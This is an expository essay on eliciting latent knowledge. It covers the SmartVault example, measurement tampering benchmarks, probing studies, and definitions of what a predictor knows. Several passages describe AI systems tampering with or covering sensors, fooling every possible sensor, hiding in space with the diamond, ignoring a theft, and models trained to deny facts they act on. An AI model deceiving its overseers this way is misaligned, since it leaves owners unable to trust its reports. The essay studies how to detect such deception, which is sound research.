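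Christiano and colleagues give an example in which someone removes a chair at 7:05 and puts an identical one in its place. They consider it unambiguously wrong for a reporter to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. If the new chair will always look like the old one, a predictor no longer needs to remember the swap at 7:06. But to forecast the swap beforehand, it probably has to work out that someone will choose a matching chair, since otherwise it would have no reason to expect the same appearance. The SmartVault's owner is in a fairly good position because the predictor evaluates each plan before the system carries it out, so a reporter could read the relevant step before anyone has swapped the diamond.

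### Measurement tampering in language models

In 2023, Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to extract this kind of knowledge from real language models. Each input was a text with one underlying fact and several yes-or-no measurements meant to reveal it. They trained the models to predict the measurements, then tried to adapt them to predict the fact itself.

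One of their four datasets is a Python version of the SmartVault. The vault is a list that contains a Diamond object, and a "protector" and a "robber" run code that may change the list. Three measurements then check whether something in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether something is as hard as a diamond, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one case, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock. Other code has already rewritten the functions that report shine and print the contents, so all three measurements are positive.

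People could be sure of the truth only for a "trusted" set of simple programs, in which the measurements were always right. For the diamond dataset, Roger and colleagues built this set from 29 simple kinds of action, and added 76 harder ones for the "untrusted" set. Training used 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. In a tenth of the untrusted programs, all the measurements were positive although the diamond was gone. The detection methods received the measurements for the untrusted programs but not the truth.

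A method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing at random scores 0.5.

| Dataset | Underlying fact | Measurements | How the detection methods did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still in the list | Shine, hardness and printed contents | Four beat the simple baselines, and the best scored 0.93 |
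| Generated stories | An AI in a story really meets its profit target | Three checks by an auditor | The best beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | A text meets a stated condition | Three features of an edited version | The best beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on the truth |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | The results of test cases | None beat the simplest baselines |

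The most successful method relied on incomplete tampering, which fools two measurements but not the third, so the three disagree. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise these cases from the model's internal state, and hoped it would also detect tampering that fooled all three. The probe worked best on the diamonds and the stories. In the other two datasets, disagreement between measurements is not strong evidence of tampering, since a program with an ordinary bug will pass some tests and fail others.

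Another method was based on the assumption that the predictor works much as it does in the camera example, computing the truth and the signs of tampering separately and predicting good measurements if it finds either. Roger and colleagues trained it to predict whether all the measurements would be positive, but excluded untrusted inputs with all-positive measurements from that part of the training. They hoped this would weaken the link between signs of tampering and the prediction, while preserving the link between the truth and the prediction. The method scored 0.89 on the diamonds. But a simpler version, which excluded those inputs from all of the training, scored 0.90, so they concluded that their explanation was unlikely to be why the method worked.

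These scores are only indirect evidence of what the predictors knew. Roger and colleagues chose tasks in which they expected a model to work out the truth in order to predict the measurements, but they acknowledge that no simple test can confirm that it does. For the stories, a probe trained on the true answers was nearly perfect, so the model's internal state contained the information, but its forecasts may not have depended on it.

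There are also signs that some of the models didn't need to know the truth to predict the measurements. A model predicting test results might check only the lines each test runs for mistakes, without working out whether the whole program is correct. Such a model would represent the measurements but not the fact behind them. In the diamond dataset, replacing Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters barely affected the models' predictions or the detection scores. Roger and colleagues took this as a hint that the models mostly relied on patterns that had little to do with their knowledge of Python. The models could still have been tracking the diamond through those patterns, but it is less clear that they understood the programs.

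Roger and colleagues left out of the test any program in which the diamond was still there but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. A diamond detector and a tampering detector would disagree about these programs, and either answer would be acceptable for discouraging tampering. Such cases also cause trouble for the loss-based definition. In the camera example, when the picture covers the lens and the diamond is still behind it, changing either fact alone leaves the forecast right, so a test that changes one feature at a time would suggest that the predictor uses neither. The test has to change both to show that the predictor uses them.

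The experiments were also easier than the real problem in some respects. The datasets were fixed, so no AI system was trying to get past the detectors. A capable chatbot could have solved some of the datasets if asked what happened, and GPT-4 supplied the "true" answers for the stories this way. Roger and colleagues did not rely on asking because they expected that, when a model understood more than people do, it would tend to answer with what people would think.

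In *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the same work, they guessed that detecting tampering was the most important and tractable class of ELK problems. A follow-up post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, argues that tampering detection is more likely to succeed than the general case of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels.

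EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes related experiments in which a model behaved normally or anomalously depending on whether the prompt contained the name Alice or Bob. A detector could score perfectly by identifying the name, without finding anything unusual in how the model reached its answer. The researchers therefore replaced the two names with varied sets of similar ones, with no name appearing in both the trusted data and the test data.

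*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for learning several concepts that fit the training labels equally well but classify some new inputs differently. For the diamond, "all three measurements are positive" and "the diamond is there" would be two such concepts. On Roger and colleagues' benchmark, the method was competitive with earlier ones even though it never used the untrusted measurements. This is encouraging for detecting tampering, but it makes the benchmark weaker evidence about latent knowledge. If a model can tell real successes from fake ones without learning to predict tampered measurements, a high score doesn't show that it acquired the knowledge by predicting them.

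## Facts the predictor holds but never uses

Suppose a thief's van stops outside the vault, and the early footage shows its number plate. The predictor works out the number, and a feature for it stays in its internal state. The van then drives off and never comes back, so changing the feature doesn't change any forecast. By the loss-based definition, the predictor doesn't know the number, even though the owner could use it to find the thief. The number is an unused fact, meaning that someone could recover it from the predictor's internal state but it doesn't affect the forecasts.

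The looser version of the definition requires only that a feature help prediction in general. Under this version, the predictor would know the plate number if the same vans kept returning on other nights, but not if number plates never helped with any forecast.

### Maps and recordings

The number plate is like the map on Flint's sunken ship, which was easy to read but guided nobody. A commenter on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* compared the map to the recording go-kart's hard drive and attributed the difficulty to two meanings of "containing knowledge". The first concerns how much knowledge a thing contains, whether or not anyone can get at it. The second also considers how easily a particular agent could extract it. Both the map and the hard drive contain knowledge in the first sense, and the hard drive fails to count only in the second.

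The map and the hard drive still differ in how much computation it takes to use them. Another reader described a disc holding 10,000 hours of video taken from ships. A helmsman could eventually work out the coastline from it, but he couldn't steer by it while he was still watching. In a discussion with Flint, someone else imagined a computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of its observations, scrambled summaries that nobody can feasibly unscramble. The hashes carry information about the world, but nobody could act on it. Flint said he wanted something like "action-readiness" in addition to information.

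The same difference can arise between two predictors. One might store the van's number as a string of characters, while the other keeps the patch of pixels that showed the plate. A reporter can look up the characters in the first, but it has to read the plate for itself in the second, so its answer depends partly on how well it reads. This seems a good reason to treat the two predictors differently. But neither predictor uses the number, so a limit on computation excludes the recording without settling whether the map counts as knowledge. To count the map, we must either drop the requirement of use or find some use for it.

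### Forecasting sensors that nobody installed

One proposal is to count a fact as known if it would improve forecasts of some other possible observation. In the earlier example, a jeweller swapped the diamond for a glass copy that looked the same on camera. An instrument that measured how well the stone conducts heat would tell the two apart. If swaps happened half the time, a predictor that didn't track them would lose 1 bit on the instrument's reading. A predictor that tracked them and gave the correct reading a probability of 0.99 would lose about 0.01 bits. On this proposal, the second predictor knows about the swap even though nobody has installed the instrument.

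However, the predictor has no output for this instrument, so someone would have to add one and train it. The limit on computation is still necessary, because without it the new output could extract the number plate from raw pixels, and recordings would count as knowledge again.

Christiano has considered catching tampering by forecasting what hypothetical sensors would read. People would install randomly chosen sensors and train a model to forecast a sensor's reading from its description. They could then describe sensors they had not installed and look at the forecasts. Christiano described two ways this might fail, but did not claim that either was likely.

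The model may recognise that a sensor doesn't exist, which could be a problem because every description in training belongs to a real sensor. A model that understands the vault well might infer from a missing sensor's description that something odd has happened to the data, and forecast accordingly. If it instead assumes, against strong evidence, that the sensor exists, its forecasts could also be very strange.

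A reader suggested countering this with doctored training data. People would film the vault, then install a microphone and train the model to predict its recording from the earlier film. A model that predicted that absent sensors record nothing would then have a high loss. This might produce a better model, but it is less helpful as a definition of knowledge. The retrained model may track facts that the original never tracked, so its predictions don't show what the original knew.

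Christiano also worries that some tampering would fool every possible sensor. He imagines an AI that secretly builds many tiny machines, which take apart the objects in the room and imitate them. If someone broke an egg, the machines would produce the sound of cracking and then the yolk. More realistically, the AI might look for sensors and tamper with any it found. The correct forecast for a hypothetical sensor might then be the false reading it would have given after being tampered with.

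In such a vault, tracking the missing diamond wouldn't improve the forecast of any possible observation, so the predictor still wouldn't count as knowing that the diamond was gone. We could avoid this by allowing an imaginary sensor that lights up exactly when the diamond is gone, even if someone tampers with the sensor. But then every fact that can be recovered from the predictor would improve the forecast of some such sensor, and the proposal would no longer require use in any meaningful sense.

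### Averaging over goals

A reader of Demski's essay suggested judging knowledge by a range of goals instead of one, so that Alice can know about things she doesn't personally care about. For a predictor, the goals could be different quantities that someone might score it on. The value of a fact would then be

value = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

where sᵢ is the number of bits that the fact saves when the predictor has to forecast quantity i, and wᵢ is the weight given to that quantity.

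Suppose the van's number is one of a million equally likely numbers. Knowing it saves about 20 bits when forecasting the number and nothing when forecasting the footage. If forecasting the number has a weight of 1 in 1,000, knowing it is worth about 0.02 bits. If the two forecasts are weighted equally, it is worth about 10 bits. The value of knowing the number therefore depends on the weights, and we can't determine the right weights by examining the predictor.

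If we gave every quantity some weight, every recoverable fact would count as known to some degree. If we weighted quantities by the owner's interests instead, fewer facts would count as known, but the predictor would, oddly, come to know the van's number on the day the owner decided to look for the van, even though nothing in the predictor had changed.

It may be clearer not to average at all, and to say instead that the predictor knows the number for the purpose of tracing the van but not for forecasting footage. This fits Flint's concession that knowledge exists with respect to a goal, which he made in reply to a reader who doubted that goal-independent knowledge would ever have a nice definition. The drawback is that "What does the predictor know?" no longer has a single answer, and the person asking has to supply a purpose.

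### Facts that a planner relies on

The SmartVault also contains a search that chooses plans, so we can look for use there too. Demski defines planning-knowledge of a fact as the ability to make plans that importantly rely on it. Roughly, if the fact were different, the system would act differently and presumably reach a similar end. Suppose a guard patrols at two o'clock, and the search picks a plan that puts up a screen at three. If the search would pick a plan that puts up the screen at two when the guard patrols at three, the system has planning-knowledge of the patrol.

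The van's number still doesn't count as known, because the search uses only forecasts, and a feature that changes no forecast under any plan can't change which plan looks best. This argument would fail if the search could read the predictor's internal state directly. The planning definition of knowledge is also narrower than the loss-based one. For example, whether a moth will cross the lens at dusk affects the footage, but probably not the choice of plan.

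What planning-knowledge offers is a way to judge how much unused facts matter. Demski distinguishes two dangers:

- **Malign use of latent knowledge.** The system relies on something people don't know to carry out a plan that looks good but isn't. In his example, it secretly launches itself and the diamond into space while the sensors show nothing wrong, and anyone who later enters the building finds it empty.
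- **Malign negligence of latent knowledge.** A burglar steals the diamond with an undetectable trick. The system understands what is happening but does nothing, because the theft doesn't affect its reward.

An unused fact can't be the basis of malign use in the SmartVault, since the search can't rely on it, but it can still be a case of malign negligence. Both dangers can arise from one plan. Suppose the search selects a plan that covers the lens with a picture of the diamond. That selection relies on the picture, which is malign use, and it would be the same whether or not the diamond was still there, which is malign negligence.

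Demski considers malign use more concerning than negligence, in some sense. If he is right, a definition that leaves out unused facts may still cover the worst cases. But an owner whose diamond is gone would also want to hear about the burglar. To cover negligence, Demski asks whether the system could have taken the fact into account, by which he means that a short, fast program exists that reads the fact from the predictor. This test would count the van's number as known, but only because it requires a fact to be easy to read from the predictor instead of requiring the predictor to use it.

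Demski also conjectures that planning-knowledge is easy to access, so a program of this kind could read any fact that a plan relies on. A reporter that gave every easily readable fact would then reveal the facts behind any malign plan. Demski hasn't proved this, and there is some reason to doubt it. A plan might depend on the guard's patrol only through millions of forecasts that the search compares, and the patrol time might not be easy to read in any one place.

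### Information that networks don't use

All this matters partly because training leaves networks with some information they don't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. They then trained a probe to tell past from present in other sentences, using the network's internal state. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

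Much of this information came from the networks' initial word representations, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random representations instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, and it was again almost the same with and without varied tenses. In a simpler experiment, they inserted the letter "c" at random into strings of "a" and "b", where it was irrelevant to the task. Probes could still detect it well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

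Training may still weaken information that it doesn't reward. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that image classifiers partly suppress features that are irrelevant to their task. Probes recover these features less accurately from the trained classifiers than from an untrained network, but more accurately than guessing would.

These networks were all classifiers. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, is closer to a pure predictor. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested which grammatical information BERT uses by removing it. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions in the internal state that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no new probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. The rest of the network then predicted the missing word from what remained. As a control, they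 deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Probe's accuracy before removal | Word accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Where phrases start | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Where phrases end | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe found phrase boundaries easily, but removing this information didn't reduce BERT's accuracy. BERT seems to have held information at this point that doesn't count as knowledge under the loss-based definition.

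In these tests, though, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Random removal lowered it to 57.5% and 57.3%, respectively. The boundaries therefore seem slightly useful in the task BERT was trained for. Elazar and colleagues also deleted the information near the end of the network, and suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internal workings, calls such information "leftover". So a fact can be unused where a probe finds it and still have contributed to the prediction.

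The results also depend on how the information is removed. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated some of these tests and found that the original method deletes much more than its target. Removing information about the grammatical relations between words cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 9%, but deleting the same number of random directions cut it to 5%. With a more precise method, accuracy fell only to 79%, and the matching random deletions barely changed it. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the tests on phrase boundaries. Excessive deletion can't explain why removing the boundaries did no harm when the word was visible, but it might explain the small drop when the word was hidden. Both methods remove only what a linear probe can find, so BERT could have kept the information in another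 form.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example of unused information in networks that count the objects in an image. In the last layer, a probe can read the total from the parts of the internal state that correspond to the objects, but changing those parts doesn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing them does affect the answer, even though a probe can barely read the total from them. One plausible explanation is that the network has moved the count elsewhere by the last layer. The middle-layer result also shows that a probe can miss information the network uses.

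A single probe can rely on both features the model uses and features it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true from the internal state of Gemma 2, a Google language model. They broke the state into thousands of features and ranked them by how much the probe relies on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting features that ranked high in both changed the model's "true" or "false" answer in 13% to 27% of cases, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe changed 6% of answers, and deleting random ones changed 1%. The gap was smaller when they chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, with 12% of answers changing for the shared features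 and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. Even so, a reporter built from such a probe would base much of its answer on features that matter little to the model.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat the distinction between held and used information as a general principle that also applies to brains. Many parts of the human visual system carry information about the category of the object a person sees, but only some of that information predicts how the person will classify it. To find out what information a network uses, they recommend interventions much like the replacement procedure.

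### Facts that language models don't state

A model may use a fact that it doesn't state. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a fact but deny knowing it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Because the fact shapes the model's other replies, a definition based on use can count it as known despite the denial.

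Cases in which the correct answer seems to have no effect are harder. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the correct answer if it was missing. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer scored higher. They computed external scores from the probabilities the model gave to words, and internal scores from a probe trained on other questions to recognise correct answers.

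One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. It never produced the full answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. Sorting the answers by probability ranked the correct answer above the wrong one in three of eight pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true raised this to five, and the probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

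On average, the internal scores showed 40% more knowledge than the best external ones, ranging from 57% more for Gemma to 14% more for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one although the model had never produced it. This is good evidence that the models held information that their answers didn't show, but weaker evidence that the information was unused, because Gekhman and colleagues compared scores and did not test how changing what the probe read would affect the output.

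Some apparently hidden knowledge does affect the output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. Its relative probabilities for "yes" and "no" still ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 89% of the time, compared with 96% for a probe. The model favoured "yes" too strongly for these differences in probability to change its answers, and correcting this bias with a single number raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

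Loss in bits detects this kind of use because it scores probabilities. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 when the conclusion is valid and 0.9 when it isn't. If the two cases are equally common, its average loss is 1.67 bits. If we swapped the feature's values between the cases, the loss would rise to 3.40 bits, although the model would still answer "yes" every time. Because the swap would raise the loss, the model counts as knowing something about validity under the loss-based definition.

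In the largest model Villuri and colleagues tested, the gap between the probe and the output almost disappeared (98.9% against 98.0%). *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) also cites a finding that the gap is near zero on MMLU and ARC, two collections of multiple-choice questions. Gekhman and colleagues' models had to recall obscure facts instead of judging a conclusion from premises in front of them, so these results don't refute their work. But the results suggest checking the output probabilities before concluding that a model doesn't use what it holds.

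Recall may also depend on the question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it. It counted as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which reversed the fact. For example, a model might be able to say that Oasis played their first concert at the Boardwalk club, but not which band played its first concert there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but couldn't recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first. Reasoning let models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

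Calderon and colleagues suggest that some of what Gekhman and colleagues found may be knowledge that the model would use in the right context. A text predictor is trained to complete passages, so a fact that helps it complete one lowers its loss there, even if the fact has no effect on a differently worded question. The looser version of the loss-based definition therefore counts the fact as known, while the strict version counts it as known only for some wordings.

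In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created this situation deliberately by training 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". They trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers, and 75% when the questions were also harder than those it had trained on.

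Whether the model uses the truth on Bob's prompts depends on the mistake Bob makes. In one addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so the model has to work out the true sum, or something close to it, to make the mistake. Asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, Bob goes by whether it lies east of Greenwich, so the true answer doesn't help the model predict his. Yet the best type of probe recovered 92% of the gap on the harder hemisphere questions. On the strict version, the model doesn't know the hemisphere when it answers as Bob. On the looser version it does, as long as the feature the probe reads also guides its answers as Alice. A reporter should give the true answer in both cases, which favours the looser version.

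The models needed this information only for Alice's prompts, and they had probably learned much of it in pretraining. The van's number, by contrast, never helps with any forecast. Mallen and colleagues mostly made small adjustments to the pretrained models, after which the best probes recovered 76% of the gap on harder questions. When they retrained all the parameters instead, the figure was 69%. This might mean that heavier training erodes knowledge it doesn't reward, but the difference is small, and training on Alice's prompts still rewarded true answers.

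## When knowledge is too spread out to report

The van's number plate was easy to read from the predictor's internal state but made no difference to its forecasts. The opposite can also happen. A predictor may rely heavily on something it has worked out, even though no short, cheap procedure reads it out as an answer. Such knowledge is diffuse, and it can become so in at least three ways:

- **Many small contributions.** Hundreds of parts each carry a faint trace of the fact, and only their total is reliable.
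- **Rules about other things.** The predictor follows many local rules, none of them about the fact, but their combined effect is much the same as if it had a rule about the fact.
- **A costly code.** The fact sits in one place, but decoding it takes a great deal of computation.

### Four hundred weak clues

As an invented example, suppose the SmartVault's predictor has 401 features, each of which is right 55% of the time about whether the diamond is there. Their errors are independent, the diamond is there on half of all nights, and the camera works normally. One feature alone lowers the average loss by less than 0.01 bits, but a majority vote of all 401 is right about 98% of the time.

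On a typical night when the diamond is there, 221 features indicate that it is and 180 indicate that it isn't. Each feature changes the odds by a factor of 0.55/0.45, so the predictor should give odds of

(0.55/0.45)²²¹⁻¹⁸⁰ = (0.55/0.45)⁴¹ ≈ 3,700 to 1

that the camera will show a diamond. If an experimenter overwrites one of the 221 correct features, the odds fall to about 2,500 to 1 and the loss rises by only 0.0002 bits. Someone who tested the features one by one would probably conclude that the predictor used none of them. Reversing all 401 at once raises the loss by almost 12 bits.

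The loss-based definition gives the right result here because a feature is any quantity that can be computed from the internal state, and the total of the votes is such a quantity. The knowledge is spread across 401 numbers, but once someone has found which numbers to add, a reporter needs only a linear probe to add them.

### Whether distributed networks have separate beliefs

The philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that if the mind is a network that spreads its information over all its connections, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

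As people ordinarily understand belief, a person can gain or lose a single belief, and one belief can cause an action while another plays no part in it. Their example is Inspector Clouseau, who hears a butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and it makes sense to ask which one did.

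Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to classify 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. They then trained another on the same statements plus one more. The two networks had different connection strengths throughout. In each network, every connection helped to store all the statements, so the researchers saw no sense in asking which stored statement had caused a given answer.

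One reply is that information can be spread over a whole network and still be separable. The Othello network represents the disc on a given square by a direction across many units, which also represent other squares. Li and colleagues could still change one square without changing the others, and the network's moves then fitted the edited board. Their experiment separates the effect of one square from the effects of the rest, much as we want to separate the effects of Clouseau's two beliefs.

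Ramsey, Stich and Garon anticipated the suggestion that beliefs are patterns of activity. They objected that such patterns come and go, while a belief such as that dogs have fur lasts even when nobody is thinking about it. This objection matters less for the SmartVault, where the owner asks whether the diamond is on the pedestal tonight, and the predictor has to work this out afresh from tonight's footage. Their argument is more of a problem for general facts stored in the predictor's parameters, such as how doors swing, because it may be impossible to change one of these without disturbing many others.

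### Dennett's chess program

The 401 clues at least produced a total that could be read. There may be nothing comparable in an example the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave in *Brainstorms* (1978). The designer of a chess program criticised a rival program by saying that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". Dennett accepted this as a true and useful description, since it helps an opponent predict the program's play. But the habit was not written anywhere in the program, and was a by-product of instructions about other things.

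For instance, the program might give points for attacking enemy pieces and for having many squares to move to. The queen is good at both, so moves that bring it out early tend to score well. Someone who examined the program's internal state in one position would find scores for the possible moves, but nothing that means "get the queen out early". To discover the habit, they would have to watch many openings or study how the rules combine.

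The queen example concerns a program's own habits, while ELK concerns facts about the world, but the same thing could happen with footage. Suppose a predictor has thousands of rules of the form "if this patch of the image was bright and nothing crossed it, it will stay bright". Together they predict that a diamond will stay where it is, although none of them refers to diamonds or objects. On ordinary nights, the bright patches depend on whether the diamond is there, so a reporter could use them to answer that question. But if someone hangs a picture of the diamond over the lens, the rules apply equally well to the picture. Nothing in the predictor tracks what is behind the picture, so a reporter that answered "the diamond is gone" would be drawing its own conclusion.

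### Arithmetic without an algorithm

Something like this collection of rules exists in real language models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four models complete sums such as "226 − 68 =". They found that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general method, like the one children learn, or a memorised table of answers. One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the probability of numbers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each makes certain answers slightly more likely, and together they make 158 the most likely.

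About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to get the arithmetic right. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern fell by 29 points from an average of 95%. Each type therefore mattered, but the others could often make up for its loss.

On average, more neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong than to the sums it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues had suspected that the model made mistakes when too few rules applied. They studied models from 2024 or earlier that treated any number up to about a thousand as a single symbol, and they warn that models that read digits separately might work differently.

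In Llama 3 8B, the process was spread over thousands of neurons, but from the sixteenth layer onwards, a linear probe could read the correct answer at the last position in the sum. A reporter could therefore give the answer to 226 minus 68. It would have trouble with a question about the method, such as whether the model borrows a ten, because the model may do nothing that corresponds to borrowing.

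### Predicting orbits without Newton

A predictor can also make excellent forecasts without the concepts that people use to explain them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* describes a transformer trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, whose forecasts were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on a single mass. The same search did find Newton's law when it was run on a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

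This is good evidence that the transformer had no general law of gravity ready to use on a new task. It is weaker evidence about how the transformer made its original forecasts, because the test measures what the model learns from further training rather than which features it had been using. Part of the task was also unfair. The force depends on the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier sun, so tracking it would have done little to improve the model's predictions of orbits.

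Some of what Newton's law describes is nevertheless easy to get from the forecasts. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are a planet's positions at three moments a short time t apart, its acceleration is roughly

(x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / t²

and this is the force divided by the planet's mass. A reporter could work it out in one line, whether or not the predictor ever did.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the transformer's design. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from its representations of the bins with an R² of only 0.86, so those representations were a poor basis for measuring distances. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. With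 a long record of past positions, their model predicted by fitting an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Johannes Kepler did. When they gave it only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of the force.

Two predictors can therefore forecast the same orbits well and know different things about them. A direct translator for the ellipse-fitting model could describe the orbit's shape, but if it stated the force, it would be adding a step that is not part of the model's computation.

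### Demski's three levels

The acceleration formula shows why it matters how much work a reporter may do. Demski distinguishes three levels of knowledge, each stricter than the one before:

- **Probabilistic knowledge** is whatever someone could infer from the predictor's internal state, given unlimited computing power. If the predictor has registered how a row of dominoes stands, it knows how they will fall, even if it has never worked this out.
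- **Computationally accessible knowledge** is whatever a short, fast program could read out. Demski's idea is that a slightly altered version of the predictor could then report it.
- **Knowledge of knowledge** requires the predictor also to know that it has the information. Demski suggests that deceiving someone requires this, since a deceiver has to know that it could have told the truth. He has no formal definition of it.

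For the middle level he does offer a provisional measure. A program receives a complete record of the predictor's computation and gives two yes-or-no outputs. The first indicates whether it can settle the question on this occasion, and the second gives the answer. If the program is K bits long and runs for T steps, its score is

K + log₂ T

and the predictor knows the fact at level L if the score is below L and the program's first output is "yes".

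Without the first output, the test would be trivial. On any given night, either a program that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" is right about the diamond, and both are very short. With the first output, a program has to be right whenever that output indicates that it can answer. A program could still use the same trick by indicating that it can answer on only one particular night, but it would need a way of recognising that night, which would make it longer.

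The measure doesn't count answers that are only usually right. A majority vote of the 401 clues is wrong on about one night in fifty, so it fails the test unless the program abstains on those nights. Demski mentions a version that would accept a fixed error rate.

He worries that the measure may leave out something the predictor knows, including the planning-knowledge behind a dangerous plan. He isn't worried if a definition credits the predictor with too much, because a reporter that gives the owner extra true information does no harm.

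### The encrypted book

Demski explains accessible knowledge with a book that describes an imaginary sorting method faster than any known one. Someone who owns the book can look up the method when asked to speed up a program, so in a practical sense she knows how to sort that fast. If her copy is encrypted and she has no key, she has to try something else. The measure barely distinguishes the two cases, though it should.

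Suppose the program is 10,000 bits long, including everything needed for decryption except the key. It takes 2²⁰ steps, about a million, to read the book and check that the text makes sense. The key is 128 bits long, and the only way to find it is to try all the possibilities. (Apart from the formula, these details are not Demski's.)

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
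| Reads an unencrypted copy | 10,000 | 2²⁰ | 10,020 |
| Decrypts the book with a key written into the program | 10,128 | 2²⁰ | 10,148 |
| Tries every key | 10,000 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 10,148 |

Trying every key multiplies the running time by 2¹²⁸ but adds only 128 to the score, an increase of just over 1%. Making the program 128 bits longer would add the same amount. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all, roughly 800 times the age of the universe.

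A separate limit on running time, such as a thousand times as long as the predictor takes, would exclude the search. But a short, fast program with the key written into it still exists, even though nobody without the key could write it, so the owner of the encrypted book would still count as knowing the method. We could exclude that program too by requiring one program to work for many books, each with its own key.

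Demski recognises that, in general, a translation may be easy to run but intractable to find. His measure counts only the computation needed to run it, but he hopes that knowledge of knowledge would also limit the computation needed to find it.

### How complex a reporter has to be

The loss-based definition excludes the encrypted book more directly. The meaning of stored encrypted text can't improve a predictor's forecasts unless the predictor decrypts the text or does something equivalent. If it does, a reporter can start from the result.

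Christiano expressed a similar hope in his discussion with Demski. If knowledge is what the predictor actually uses to get a low loss, then perhaps

complexity of the reporter ≤ complexity of the part of the predictor that uses the fact + a term for people's concepts

where the last term depends only on how complex people's own model of the world is. The reasoning seems to be that a predictor that uses a fact must contain some machinery for reading it, which the reporter could borrow. The reporter would then only have to express the result in words people use.

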